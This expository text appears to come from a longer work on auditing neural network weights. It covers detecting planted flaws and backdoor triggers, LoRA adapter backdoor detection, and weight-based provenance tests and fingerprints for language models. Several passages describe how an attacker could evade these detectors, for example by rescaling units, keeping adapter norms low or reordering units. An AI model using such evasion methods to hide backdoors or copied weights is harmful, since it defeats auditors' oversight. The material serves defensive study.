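Nusrat and Nusrat trained 21 networks with 433 parameters each. Three were healthy, and the other 18 each had one planted flaw. In 12 of them, the training data gave the network no need to learn one rule. For instance, the cord rule was broken only in requests that also had a missing structure, so a network could get every training case right by checking for missing structures and ignoring the cord. After training, the three networks with this flaw missed at least 99.9% of the requests that broke the cord rule alone. Three more networks had a shifted threshold,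 so they reacted only when the cord limit was more than 3 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) below the achievable dose. The last three had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of tumour volumes in which the network ignored a missing structure.

The first statistic is meant to detect inputs that the network hardly uses. For each rule, it is the average norm of the first weight matrix's columns for the inputs that belong only to that rule. Each column's norm is the square root of that input's energy. The rule with the lowest average is the suspect. Like the input energies, these averages do not depend on unit order.

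In the running example, the column norms are 3 for the first input and 5 for the second. If the first input had never mattered during training, unit A might have ended up with incoming weights of (0.1, 0) instead of (3, 0). The norms would then be 0.1 and 5, and the neglected input would stand out.

This statistic correctly identified the silenced rule in all 20 networks that had one: the 12 in the panel, four from a pilot study, and four larger networks with up to 4,801 parameters. A random guess among four rules would be right a quarter of the time. The statistic detected none of the three shifted thresholds or the three triggers, because a network with a shifted threshold still uses the cord inputs as much as a healthy one does, and a network with a trigger still checks for missing structures in all but a few cases.

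The second statistic looks for the point at which a unit switches on. The networks receive each dose as (Gy − 50)/10. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight w on the achievable cord dose, a weight of −w on the cord limit, and a bias b. Its weighted sum is

w × (achievable dose − limit)/10 + b,

which, for positive w, rises above zero once the achievable dose exceeds the limit by more than −10b/w. With w = 2 and b = −0.54, for example, the unit switches on at a difference of 2.7 Gy. Nusrat and Nusrat computed this for every unit driven mainly by the two cord inputs and took the smallest value in each network. This minimum does not depend on unit order either.

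The earliest cord unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy in the three networks with a shifted threshold, and at 0.03 Gy or less in every other network that had a cord unit. The difference is large because moving a threshold mostly changes a bias, and a column norm does not include biases.

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by the same positive number leaves b/w and the switch-on point unchanged, but it changes the column norms. In the running example, doubling A's incoming weights raises the first column norm from 3 to 6 while the second stays at 5, so the second input now has the lowest norm. This did not matter here because the networks came straight from training, but someone who wanted to hide a silenced rule could rescale the units that still have small weights on the rule's inputs.

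Nusrat and Nusrat chose both statistics after they knew what kinds of flaw they had planted, which limits what an auditor can infer from the results. The first statistic picks out the rule with the lowest average, and there is always one, even in a healthy network. It can locate a silenced rule, but an auditor would need a cutoff to decide whether there is one. The second is useful only to someone who already suspects the cord rule. Only three networks had shifted thresholds, all with the same shift in the same rule.

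Claude Opus 5.5, the language model that read the weights in the study, did not know which kinds of flaw to look for. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, including all 15 with a silenced rule or a shifted threshold but only one of the three with a trigger. Its answers on the shifted thresholds show that it computed switch-on points itself. When Nusrat and Nusrat withheld the weights, it guessed the jawbone rule all three times and described the wrong kind of error, so its diagnoses depended on the weights.

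Claude also repaired all 16 networks in which it had named the flaw, changing a median of three parameters. Some repairs used weights of 100,000 or more, which are too large for 16-bit arithmetic. In that format, most of these networks sent every request to automated planning, which is the more dangerous of the two possible errors.

Claude did much worse at recognising healthy networks. The panel and the pilot study included five. Claude cleared two without prompting and a third only when told to answer at once. It raised a false alarm about another and never reached a verdict on the last. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this the most important result for clinical use, because a hospital needs to know when nothing is wrong.

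### Finding triggers in sorted weights

Hidden triggers are the hardest of these faults to see in a single unit, but an auditor with many examples of clean and sabotaged networks can look for a pattern across thousands of weights. Huster, Lin and colleagues did this in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), using logistic regression, a simple classification method. It multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability that the network contains a trigger.

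The method treats the weight at each position in the file as a separate measurement, so each position has to mean the same thing in every network. This isn't true of networks trained from different random starting weights. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting all the numbers in each array. In the running example, W₁ then becomes 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 4 for all six orders, and the last position always holds the largest weight. A sorted array is a very detailed list of quantiles. It keeps every value but doesn't record which unit and input each value belongs to.

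The table compares the method with and without sorting. The score is the area under the curve, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Starting point | Network and task | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Small convolutional network, digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random weights | ResNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Random weights | ResNet, photographs in 100 classes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random weights | Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
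| Shared pretrained model | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Shared pretrained model | ResNet, street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Shared pretrained model | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

For two of the four sets trained from random weights, the unsorted method performed close to chance, and sorting raised its score to 0.87 or higher. For the networks that started from a shared pretrained model, sorting made the results worse. Those networks had kept that model's unit order, so each position already meant the same thing in all of them, and sorting discarded that information.

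Total energies alone were much less useful. When Huster and colleagues compared average norms in one set of classifiers, they could not tell the networks with triggers from those without. A network with a trigger might be expected to have larger weights, because it has to react strongly to a small cue. A more flexible method that used the norm of each array separately was right 64% of the time. The norms therefore contained some information about the triggers, but they could not explain why.

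To work well, the method needs about 50 labelled networks that have the same design and resemble the network being audited. On small clothing classifiers, it learned from one kind of trigger and detected another, scoring between 0.83 and 1.0 after sorting. It scored 0.52 in a competition round where the test networks differed more from the training networks. The best competing method in that round scored 0.93 using trigger inversion, which runs the network and searches for an input change that sets off the hidden behaviour.

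That round was part of TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden triggers. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available. On large models its performance drops sharply, because the traces of a trigger become statistically insignificant. The report describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew, although it needs far more computation. It also finds that a detector built for images often fails on language, and that models can accidentally develop weaknesses that resemble planted triggers, which makes it harder to tell a sabotaged model from a flawed one.

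More recent work on language models has focused on LoRA adapters, small files that modify a model by adding a product of two thin matrices, BA, to some of its weight matrices. Auditors can examine BA alone, without the billions of original weights that would otherwise obscure the change. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that spectral and geometric measures of the added weights perfectly separated clean from sabotaged adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norms of BA also separated the two perfectly in one set of adapters trained with several random seeds.

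Reordering the model's hidden units does not change the energy or spectrum of BA. The ratio of B's norm to A's, another measure in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, is less reliable because doubling B and halving A quadruples it without changing BA.

A method that separates adapters perfectly within one collection may still fail on an adapter from an unknown source. Anything that makes the added weights larger, including more training or a higher learning rate, raises their norm, so a clean adapter trained in an unusual way could look suspicious. An attacker who knows the test could also try to keep the norms low. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* leaves such attackers, and larger differences between training and test adapters, to future work. Nusrat and Nusrat point out that an attacker can build some triggers that no efficient inspection of the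 weights would reveal.

### Comparison with running the model

An auditor who can run the model can often estimate its accuracy faster and more reliably by testing it on a few labelled examples. Kumar and Najan's regression was off by 7.5 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 networks from known families. By simple sampling theory, testing a network on 30 random labelled photographs gives an average error of at most about 7 points, whatever activation function the network uses.

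To check the clinical networks for faults, Nusrat and Nusrat could write the four rules as a short program and compare its decisions with each network's on 399,528 requests. Testing all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds in total.

| Networks | Lowest column norm | Earliest switch-on point | Claude reading the weights | Errors when tested against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silenced rule (12) | found 12 | found 0 | found 12 | 10,523 to 76,876 |
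| Shifted threshold (3) | found 0 | found 3 | found 3 | 10,523 to 76,876 |
| Hidden trigger (3) | found 0 | found 0 | found 1 | 354 to 473 |
| Healthy (3) | always names a rule | no alarm | cleared 2, one under pressure | 0 to 3 |

The error counts separate every flawed network from every healthy one, which neither statistic nor Claude managed. Claude could also find most flaws without the weights if it could run the network. When Nusrat and Nusrat let it choose up to 150 requests and see the network's answers, it found the flaw in all five networks it tested that had a silenced rule or shifted threshold, taking two to three minutes for each. It correctly reported no flaw in the one healthy network it tested.

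Liu and Yang made the comparison more directly with their networks that predict patient deaths. They gave GPT-6 Astra a calculation tool that contained the network's weights in some runs and only returned the network's predictions in others. Astra found the planted relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and all 12 with only predictions, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. When it had the weights but no tool, it was reliable on networks of 353 weights but found the relationship in only four of six runs on networks of 3,457.

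Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. A short script that used only predictions found almost the same group in under a second, although it put the age boundary at 70. They designed the script knowing what kind of group to look for, much as Nusrat and Nusrat did with their two statistics. Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to compute mattered and access to the weights did not.

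That conclusion applies to small networks with smooth behaviour and up to 20 inputs, where a few thousand well-chosen tests cover most of what the network can do. It does not extend to rare triggers. In the clinical networks, the trigger fired only when a structure was missing and the tumour volume fell within a range of 4 cubic centimetres. Only about 1 in 400 random test requests met both conditions. Claude found one of the three triggers by choosing its own tests, but the range it described was 4.5 times too wide.

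The 399,528 requests in the rule-based test left out the trigger's range. The test still flagged all three trigger networks because of 354 to 473 errors that were side effects of imperfect training. A more carefully made trigger might not cause such errors. A large enough set of random requests would still include some in a range this wide, but a trigger that depends on an exact combination of several inputs could go undetected in any practical number of tests. Language models have far more possible inputs, and Reese and colleagues describe detecting triggers in them as an unsolved problem.

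## When shared unit order shows common origin

The arbitrary order of hidden units can help an auditor determine where a model came from, although it makes judging the model's accuracy or finding its faults harder. Chance determines each network's order, so two networks trained separately should not share the same one, but further training usually preserves it. If thousands of units in one model each most closely resemble the unit at the same position in another, then almost certainly either one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor.

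Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, which is true if each model started from its own random weights. They treat only the starting weights as random, so two models with different starting weights count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs.

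### The permutation test

The test compares two models with the same architecture.

1. Choose a measure of similarity that compares the files position by position, such as the distance between their weights, where a smaller distance means more similar.
2. Compute the similarity of the two files as they stand.
3. Reorder the first model's hidden units at random and compute the similarity again. Do this T times.
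4. Count the reordered copies that are at least as similar to the second model as the original is. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(T + 1).

The reordered copies stand in for other training runs. If the models are independent, training was as likely to produce any of these copies as the original, so the original should not be unusually close to the second model.

For example, suppose the first file is the running example and the second is the same network after one training step, with its units still in the order A, B, C. The table gives the total squared distance between the two files' weights for each order of the first file's units.

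| Order of the first file | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (original) | 0.005 |
| A, C, B | 19.9 |
| C, B, A | 44.0 |
| B, A, C | 52.0 |
| B, C, A | 57.9 |
| C, A, B | 57.9 |

The original order is by far the closest, but one of the six orders has to come first, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Three units are too few for convincing evidence, however good the match.

A wide layer has far too many orders to list, so the auditor draws some at random. Suppose two large files are at a distance of 40, and 99 randomly reordered copies of one file are all at distances between 55 and 60 from the other. No copy is at a distance of 40 or less, so b = 0 and the p-value is 1/100 = 0.01. If 36 of the copies had been that close, the p-value would have been 0.37. With 99 reorderings, the p-value cannot go below 0.01 even if the two files are at a distance of 1, because only the rank counts.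 A p-value of one in a million would take at least 999,999 reorderings, each followed by a comparison of all the weights.

The 1s in the formula count the original order as one of the candidates. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that much published software leaves them out, which understates the p-value by about 1/T and can make it exactly zero. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact if the reorderings drawn are all different and exclude the original order. Zhu and colleagues instead allow repeats and break ties at random. The last line of their printed algorithm returns 0 when the original beats every copy, although they report 0.01 in that case.

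### What the theorem assumes

Zhu and colleagues prove that if the models are independent, the p-value is equally likely to be any of 1/(T + 1), 2/(T + 1) and so on up to 1. With 99 reorderings, an unrelated pair therefore has a 1% chance of scoring 0.01. The theorem needs two assumptions about the first model. Its starting weights must come from a distribution that reordering does not change, and its training must satisfy

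π(A(θ₀)) = A(π(θ₀)),

where θ₀ is the starting weights, A is the training procedure and π is any reordering. Tsuchida and colleagues' proof of exchangeability rests on the same two properties. Here they make the original equally likely to have any rank among its reordered copies.

A training program that sets each unit's learning rate by its index breaks the second assumption. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also breaks it if one treats the list of switched-off units as fixed. Zhu and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for randomized training, and it covers dropout.

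Neither version assumes anything about how the second model was produced, so a developer who knows how its own model was trained can rely on the stated false alarm rate without trusting whoever supplied the other model.

### Matching units instead of drawing reorderings

Zhu and colleagues also describe a faster test with no floor at 0.01. It takes one layer from each model, computes the cosine similarity between every unit in one and every unit in the other, and uses an assignment algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching. It then measures how well the matching agrees with the file order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

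r = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₕ²) / (h(h² − 1)).

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's index and the index of its match. If every unit matches the unit with the same index, r is 1. If the second file lists the running example's units as C, A, B, then units 1, 2 and 3 match units 2, 3 and 1. The squared differences add up to 6, so r is −0.5.

If the models are independent, every matching is equally likely, so the distribution of r is already known and the auditor does not have to simulate it. The quantity r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) approximately follows a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. For a layer of 1,000 units and a correlation of only 0.5, it is about 18.2, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁴. An auditor could never draw enough random reorderings to estimate a probability that small.

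The exact exponent means little, though. For a perfect match, the formula gives a p-value of zero, but the true probability of one arising by chance is 1/h! for h units, or about 10⁻²⁵⁶⁸ for 1,000 units. Zhu and colleagues report any p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ as 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, a limit of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

Different layers can be reordered separately, so their p-values are independent if the models are independent. Fisher's method combines the p-values by adding their logarithms. For example, two p-values of 0.01 combine to about 0.001.

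### Results on 21 language models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and publicly documented histories. The models belong to six families and form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The permutation test used 99 reorderings of the MLP units and the residual stream. Two matching tests compared MLP units in all 32 layers, one by their weights in up_proj and the other by their activations on random tokens. All three tests detected all 69 related pairs. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama-2-7B, where "tiny" means 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less.

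| Model | Related? | Permutation test | Matched weights | Matched activations | Difference in outputs (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | no | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −11.10 |
| Amber | no | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | no | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 | −8.38 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | yes | 0.01 | tiny | tiny | −10.87 |
| CodeLlama-7B | yes | 0.01 | tiny | tiny | −10.62 |
| Llemma-7B | yes | 0.01 | tiny | tiny | −10.24 |

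Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest case. It was further trained from CodeLlama, which was further trained from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues put the total training since Llama 2 at 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the amount used for Llama 2. Its weights had changed a lot by then. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.51 against Llama-2-7B on a direct measure of parameter similarity, compared with more than 0.99 for models with much less extra training. A score of 0.51 is hard to interpret alone. Reordered copies provide a baseline because they contain the same weights in a different order. This may explain why the permutation test works with raw distances, which earlier researchers had found unreliable because some related models were further apart than unrelated ones.

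The tests also should not indicate common origin when two models are merely similar. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the same design and data, but with different starting weights and data order. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The p-values from the three tests ranged from 0.06 to 0.93, so learning from the same data had not produced a shared order.

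The weight-matching test again gave a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less when comparing Llama-2-70B with Miqu-70B, a model that had leaked from the company Mistral. When comparing Llama-2-70B with Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same architecture, the p-value was 0.57.

### Why an invariant statistic fails here

The permutation test needs a statistic that changes when the units are reordered. An order-invariant statistic, such as the difference between two models' total energies, is the same for the original and all 99 reordered copies. Because all 100 values tie, the rank depends only on random tie-breaking, and the p-value is equally likely to be any multiple of 0.01 from 0.01 to 1, even if one file is an exact copy of the other. Spectral fingerprints therefore need a different baseline. The distance that remains after alignment has the same problem, because alignment finds the same best match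 whatever order the units started in.

Comparing outputs also fails because reordering the units leaves the outputs unchanged. The raw difference in outputs is not a good guide to common origin either. In the table, the related models CodeLlama and Llemma differ more from Llama-2-7B than the unrelated models LLaMA-7B and Amber do.

Someone can easily remove the evidence by reordering a model's units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues applied a combination of function-preserving changes, including reordering, to Llama-2-7B and compared the result with the original. The two models gave identical outputs, but the matching tests gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.32. A high p-value is therefore not evidence that two models are independent.

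A scrambled unit order is not evidence of theft. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) recommends reordering units as a security measure, because attackers who hide malware in a model's weights need those weights to stay in place to extract it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the method moves about 60% of the parameters with almost no effect on performance. A company might reorder every model it downloads as a precaution.

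### A test that survives reordering

Zhu and colleagues designed another test for models that someone may have disguised. Each unit in a gated MLP has two values, one from gate_proj and one from up_proj. The auditor runs both models on the same text and matches their units twice, once by the gate values and once by the up values. The test then correlates the two matchings with each other instead of with the file order.

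Suppose the original model lists its units as A, B, C and a suspect model lists them as C, A, B. Matching the gate rows and matching the up rows both pair the original's units 1, 2 and 3 with the suspect's units 2, 3 and 1, so the two matchings agree perfectly even though the files list the units in different orders. To hide the relationship by reordering, someone would have to move the gate rows and the up rows differently. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that doing so would generally change what the model computes. On the disguised copy of Llama-2-7B, this test again gave a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less.

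The p-values are no longer exact, because the theorem relies on randomly reordering one model's units, which has no effect on this statistic. Two independently trained models might both develop a unit with similar gate and up values, and both matchings would then tend to pair those units. Zhu and colleagues therefore checked the 141 unrelated pairs among the 21 models. The scores for these pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, while all 69 related pairs scored 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less.

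This is good evidence that the test separates the two groups, but 141 pairs from six families are too few to show how rarely an unrelated pair would score 10⁻¹⁰. The two models trained on the same data also leave some doubt, because their scores fell from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.03 as training went on. Four related measurements could easily fall in this order by chance, but they would also do so if similar training slowly made the units more alike. A longer run would help to show which explanation is right.

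Zhu and colleagues also replaced each MLP layer of Vicuna-7B v1.5, one at a time, with a randomly initialised layer that they trained to reproduce the original layer's outputs. Compared with the matching layers of Llama-2-7B, the new layers scored between 10⁻²⁶ and 10⁻⁶¹⁴. An evader would therefore gain little by retraining layers this way. But the test can also flag a layer trained to imitate another, even if nobody copied the weights.

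The test can also compare individual layers. Meta had said it made Llama-3.2-3B by cutting down Llama-3.1-8B. The test matched each of the smaller model's 28 layers to a layer of the larger one, which showed that Meta had dropped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29.

### Later tests

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, try to combine resistance to reordering with a statistical guarantee. They start with the models' embedding tables, which have one row per token, so only the order of the n columns is in doubt. Their method finds the rotation that best turns one table into the other, and then the permutation closest to that rotation. It adds up the rotation's entries in the positions where the permutation has a 1. The total, c, equals n if the rotation is exactly a permutation. Their bound is

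p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2).

The exponential term bounds the chance that a random rotation comes this close to one particular permutation, and the factor n! accounts for searching over all permutations. For n = 896, the bound falls below 1 only when c exceeds about 102.

Zhang and Goldstein tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B after replacing its embedding table with one initialised to zeros and trained with a different tokeniser. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5, which is not significant. After 3.28 billion it was 179.6 (p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰), and by 4.82 billion the method matched all 896 columns correctly. The new table had to be in the original order to work with the rest of the model, which had kept that order.

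The guarantee assumes that every rotation is equally likely for unrelated models, which is a stronger assumption than that every reordering is equally likely. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that the optimiser Adam does not treat all rotations alike, but their experiment supports the method. They trained four small language models, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models matched if they shared a seed and did not match otherwise, regardless of their training data.

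The starting weights can also leave traces in a model's behaviour. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random text to untrained transformers. One model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token after 10.2% of the sequences, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. With another seed, the most common prediction was a different token, at 6.35%. Reordering the hidden units cannot hide such preferences. Li and colleagues report that the preferences persist through training and can distinguish models that differ only in their starting weights. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, argue that distinguishing such models is a harder and more informative test than recognising fine-tuned copies, the test used in most earlier work.

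If the suspect's weights are not available, a developer may be able to use its own training data instead. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests of whether another model, or a piece of text, is independent of the developer's model. These tests require either a lot of text from the suspect or retraining several models. An outside auditor would also need the developer to share its training data, which many developers refuse to do.

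### What a positive result leaves open

A low p-value from the permutation test is evidence that two models' starting weights were not independent, but copying is only one possible reason. Two laboratories that ran the same public code with the same random seed could start from identical weights without exchanging a file. Zhang and Goldstein explicitly count such models as related. An auditor should therefore ask how each developer chose its starting weights before concluding that anyone copied a trained model.

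The result also does not show which model came first. Zhu and colleagues note that their tests cannot distinguish a model and its fine-tuned version from two models with a common ancestor, and Zhang and Goldstein cannot yet reconstruct family trees either. Miqu and Llama-2-70B would look just as related if Llama 2 had come from Miqu. A dishonest developer could fine-tune someone else's model and present the result as the original. The auditor therefore needs dated records as well as the weights.

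Shared origin does not show whether anyone broke a licence. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases that illustrate this. Miqu became public because an employee of one of Mistral's business partners leaked a model that the partner had received legitimately. The legitimate copy and the leaked one would give the same test result. The team behind Llama3-V released a model derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, and withdrew it after public criticism. A test could have confirmed the shared origin, but not the missing attribution, which was the violation. Zhang and Goldstein say that their method is not designed for direct accusations, and that acting on a match first requires legal and ethical judgement.

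Tests of unit order give little evidence about whether one model learned from another's outputs. FuseLLM-7B combines Llama-2-7B with OpenLLaMA and MPT through their output distributions instead of their weights. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured its parameter similarity at 0.9997 to Llama-2-7B, 0.02 to OpenLLaMA and 0.00 to MPT. A test of unit order would probably link FuseLLM to Llama 2 but not to the other two models.

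## Fingerprints that ignore unit order

Tests for whether two models share the same unit order stop working once someone reorders the copied model's units. Reordering does not change a fingerprint made from order-invariant statistics.

Most fingerprints of this kind take four steps. The auditor first computes one number for each weight matrix, such as its total energy. Listing the numbers for one type of matrix from the first layer to the last gives a sequence. The auditor then measures how well two models' sequences agree, often with the Pearson correlation

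r = Σ(aₗ − ā)(bₗ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₗ − ā)² × Σ(bₗ − b̄)²),

where aₗ and bₗ are the two models' numbers for layer l, and ā and b̄ are their averages. Finally, the auditor averages r over the types of matrix and calls the models related if the result is above a threshold.

Suppose the statistic has values 2, 3, 5 and 4 in one model's four layers. A second model with values 4, 6, 10 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with the first, because doubling every value doesn't change the correlation. A third model with values 3, 2, 4 and 5 has a correlation of 0.6 with the first.

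Sequences can also agree for reasons unrelated to descent. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98, although they share only a rising trend. If weights change similarly with depth in most transformers, unrelated models will get high scores too.

### Standard deviations and energies

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compute the standard deviation of all the entries in the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention block. They compare two models by correlating each of the four resulting sequences separately. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its sequences by linear interpolation, which assumes the numbers change smoothly with depth. They tested the method on models with documented histories. For example, the sequences for Llama-3.1-70B and a version Nvidia fine-tuned were almost identical. They warn the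 method may be unreliable for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues use the square root of each matrix's total energy (the sum of its squared entries), which is nearly the same measure as the standard deviation. If a matrix has N entries with mean m, its variance is its energy divided by N, minus m². The mean is usually close to zero in a large layer, so the standard deviation is roughly the root energy divided by √N. Dividing by √N doesn't change the correlation if all layers have the same shape. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues also include the three MLP matrices. This probably helps, since Zhang and colleagues, using power-law exponents, found that MLP matrices differ more between independently trained models than attention matrices do.

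Chen and colleagues scored three groups of model pairs with both measures and with two others, HuRef and AWM, which compare whole matrices. The table gives the lowest and highest scores in each group.

| Measure | Different developers (27 pairs) | Same series, different size (10 pairs) | Same base model (20 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 0.99 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
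| Root energies | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.93 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| HuRef | −0.10 to 0.38 | not applicable | 0.996 to 1.000 |
| AWM | 0.0003 to 0.008 | 0.0007 to 0.67 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

All four measures separated models with a shared base from the rest. Chen and colleagues also wanted to recognise models from the same series, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Root energies did this better than standard deviations, with an area under the curve of 0.850 compared with 0.655.

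Chen and colleagues have less evidence than readers might expect from their figure of "over 110" pairs. There are 57 distinct pairs, and they counted each a second time after adding slight noise to the weights. The 27 pairs from different developers involve only eight models. Chen and colleagues describe their scores as stable under noise, but the root-energy score for two Gemma models of different sizes fell from 0.62 to 0.03. Such slight noise should hardly change a sum of millions of squares, so something else may have differed between the two calculations.

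### Exponents and attention products

Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint is the ranking of layers by exponent that they also used to predict benchmark scores. To test whether it can identify the base model that another model was derived from, they took 128 models derived from eight known bases and matched each to the base with the most similar fingerprint. They matched 126 correctly (98.44%). The method had some trouble telling apart versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B.

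That is a good result for sorting known descendants, but every model in the test descended from one of the eight bases, and the method had to choose one. The test therefore did not measure how often the method would link a model to a base it did not come from.

Energies and exponents also change if someone rescales individual units. Two other designs avoid this by using products of attention matrices, and they keep many numbers per layer. SELF, by Zhang, Xu and Zheng, takes the 256 largest singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K in each of the first eight layers. It normalizes each list to unit length, then sums the absolute differences between two models' lists. A total below 24 counts as a match.

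Such fingerprints can survive further training because a small change to a matrix moves its singular values only slightly. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value can move by more than the spectral norm of the change. In the running example, the training step from earlier changes W₁ by a matrix with a spectral norm of about 0.035, so the singular values can move by at most about 0.035. They go from 5 and 3 to about 4.99 and 2.99.

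The distance from Llama-2-7B was 0.8 for its chat version and about 12.7 for CodeLlama and Llemma, which were trained much further. The nearest unrelated model, Mistral-7B, was at 34.5. On a benchmark of 65 models from seven families, SELF was right 99.6% of the time, and it found 97.9% of related pairs at a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Zhang, Xu and Zheng chose the threshold of 24 for its accuracy on the same benchmark, though any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99% accuracy. The choice of layers mattered more, since using the last eight layers instead of the first eight put some unrelated models closer than some related ones.

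*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced GhostSpec, which uses the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O from every layer. It keeps the largest values, rescales each list to run from 0 to 1, and computes the mean squared difference between every layer of one model and every layer of the other. An algorithm then matches the layers in order so that the total difference, plus a penalty for each skipped layer, is as small as possible. Skipping layers lets it match a shallow model to the deeper one it came from. A version of Llama-2-7B cut down to 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.89 against the original, while the unrelated models Qwen2.5-7B and OPT-6.7B scored 0.00 and 0.50.

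### Designs that compare whole matrices

Other designs use far more of the weights. HuRef provides two measures, both of which Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tested. The first is the cosine similarity of the two models' weights, compared position by position, which depends on unit order. The second uses the table that turns tokens into numbers. If E contains the rows for a chosen set of tokens, the matrix

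E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ

has one row and one column per token. Reordering the residual stream multiplies E by Pᵀ and both weight matrices by P, and these changes cancel. Since the tokeniser fixes which token each row belongs to, the auditor can compare the two models' matrices entry by entry.

AWM aligns the coordinates of two models, then compares their attention weights with centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Chen and colleagues report scores below 0.01 for every pair from different developers and at least 0.997 for every pair with a shared base. Most pairs from the same series also scored below 0.1. These low scores are useful to an auditor looking for copied weights, because models of different sizes usually start from separate random weights, though Chen and colleagues count them as a weakness. The exception was Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which scored 0.67,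 suggesting that Mixtral inherited weights from the smaller model.

Comparing directions can also show how much a descendant has changed. Chen and colleagues compute the top 256 left singular vectors of each matrix in both models and measure how well the two sets align. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of an instruction dataset gave a score of 0.976, and using the whole dataset gave 0.889. But this measure depends on unit order. If one file stores the running example in the order A, B, C and another in the order C, A, B, the worst-aligned direction of W₁ scores 0.48 instead of 1, even though the networks compute the same function.

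### The Pangu Pro MoE dispute

In July 2025, a fingerprint of this kind led to a public accusation against Huawei. On June 30, the company had released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block is split into several smaller networks and each token uses only some of them. On July 4, Yoon and colleagues, who call themselves the Honest AGI Community, posted their paper on GitHub. They claimed that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, that is, converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further. They also accused Huawei of misreporting how it had trained the model.

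Yoon and colleagues' main evidence was the correlation between the standard deviations of Pangu's and Qwen2.5-14B's attention matrices, which averaged 0.927 (0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs). Most correlations among the twelve models they compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. The MLP matrices of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar curves. As a precedent, Yoon and colleagues showed that a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from Qwen-1.8B still resembled its source.

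The accusers also cited as evidence a notice in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost. The article described the accusation's author as an unnamed person claiming to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

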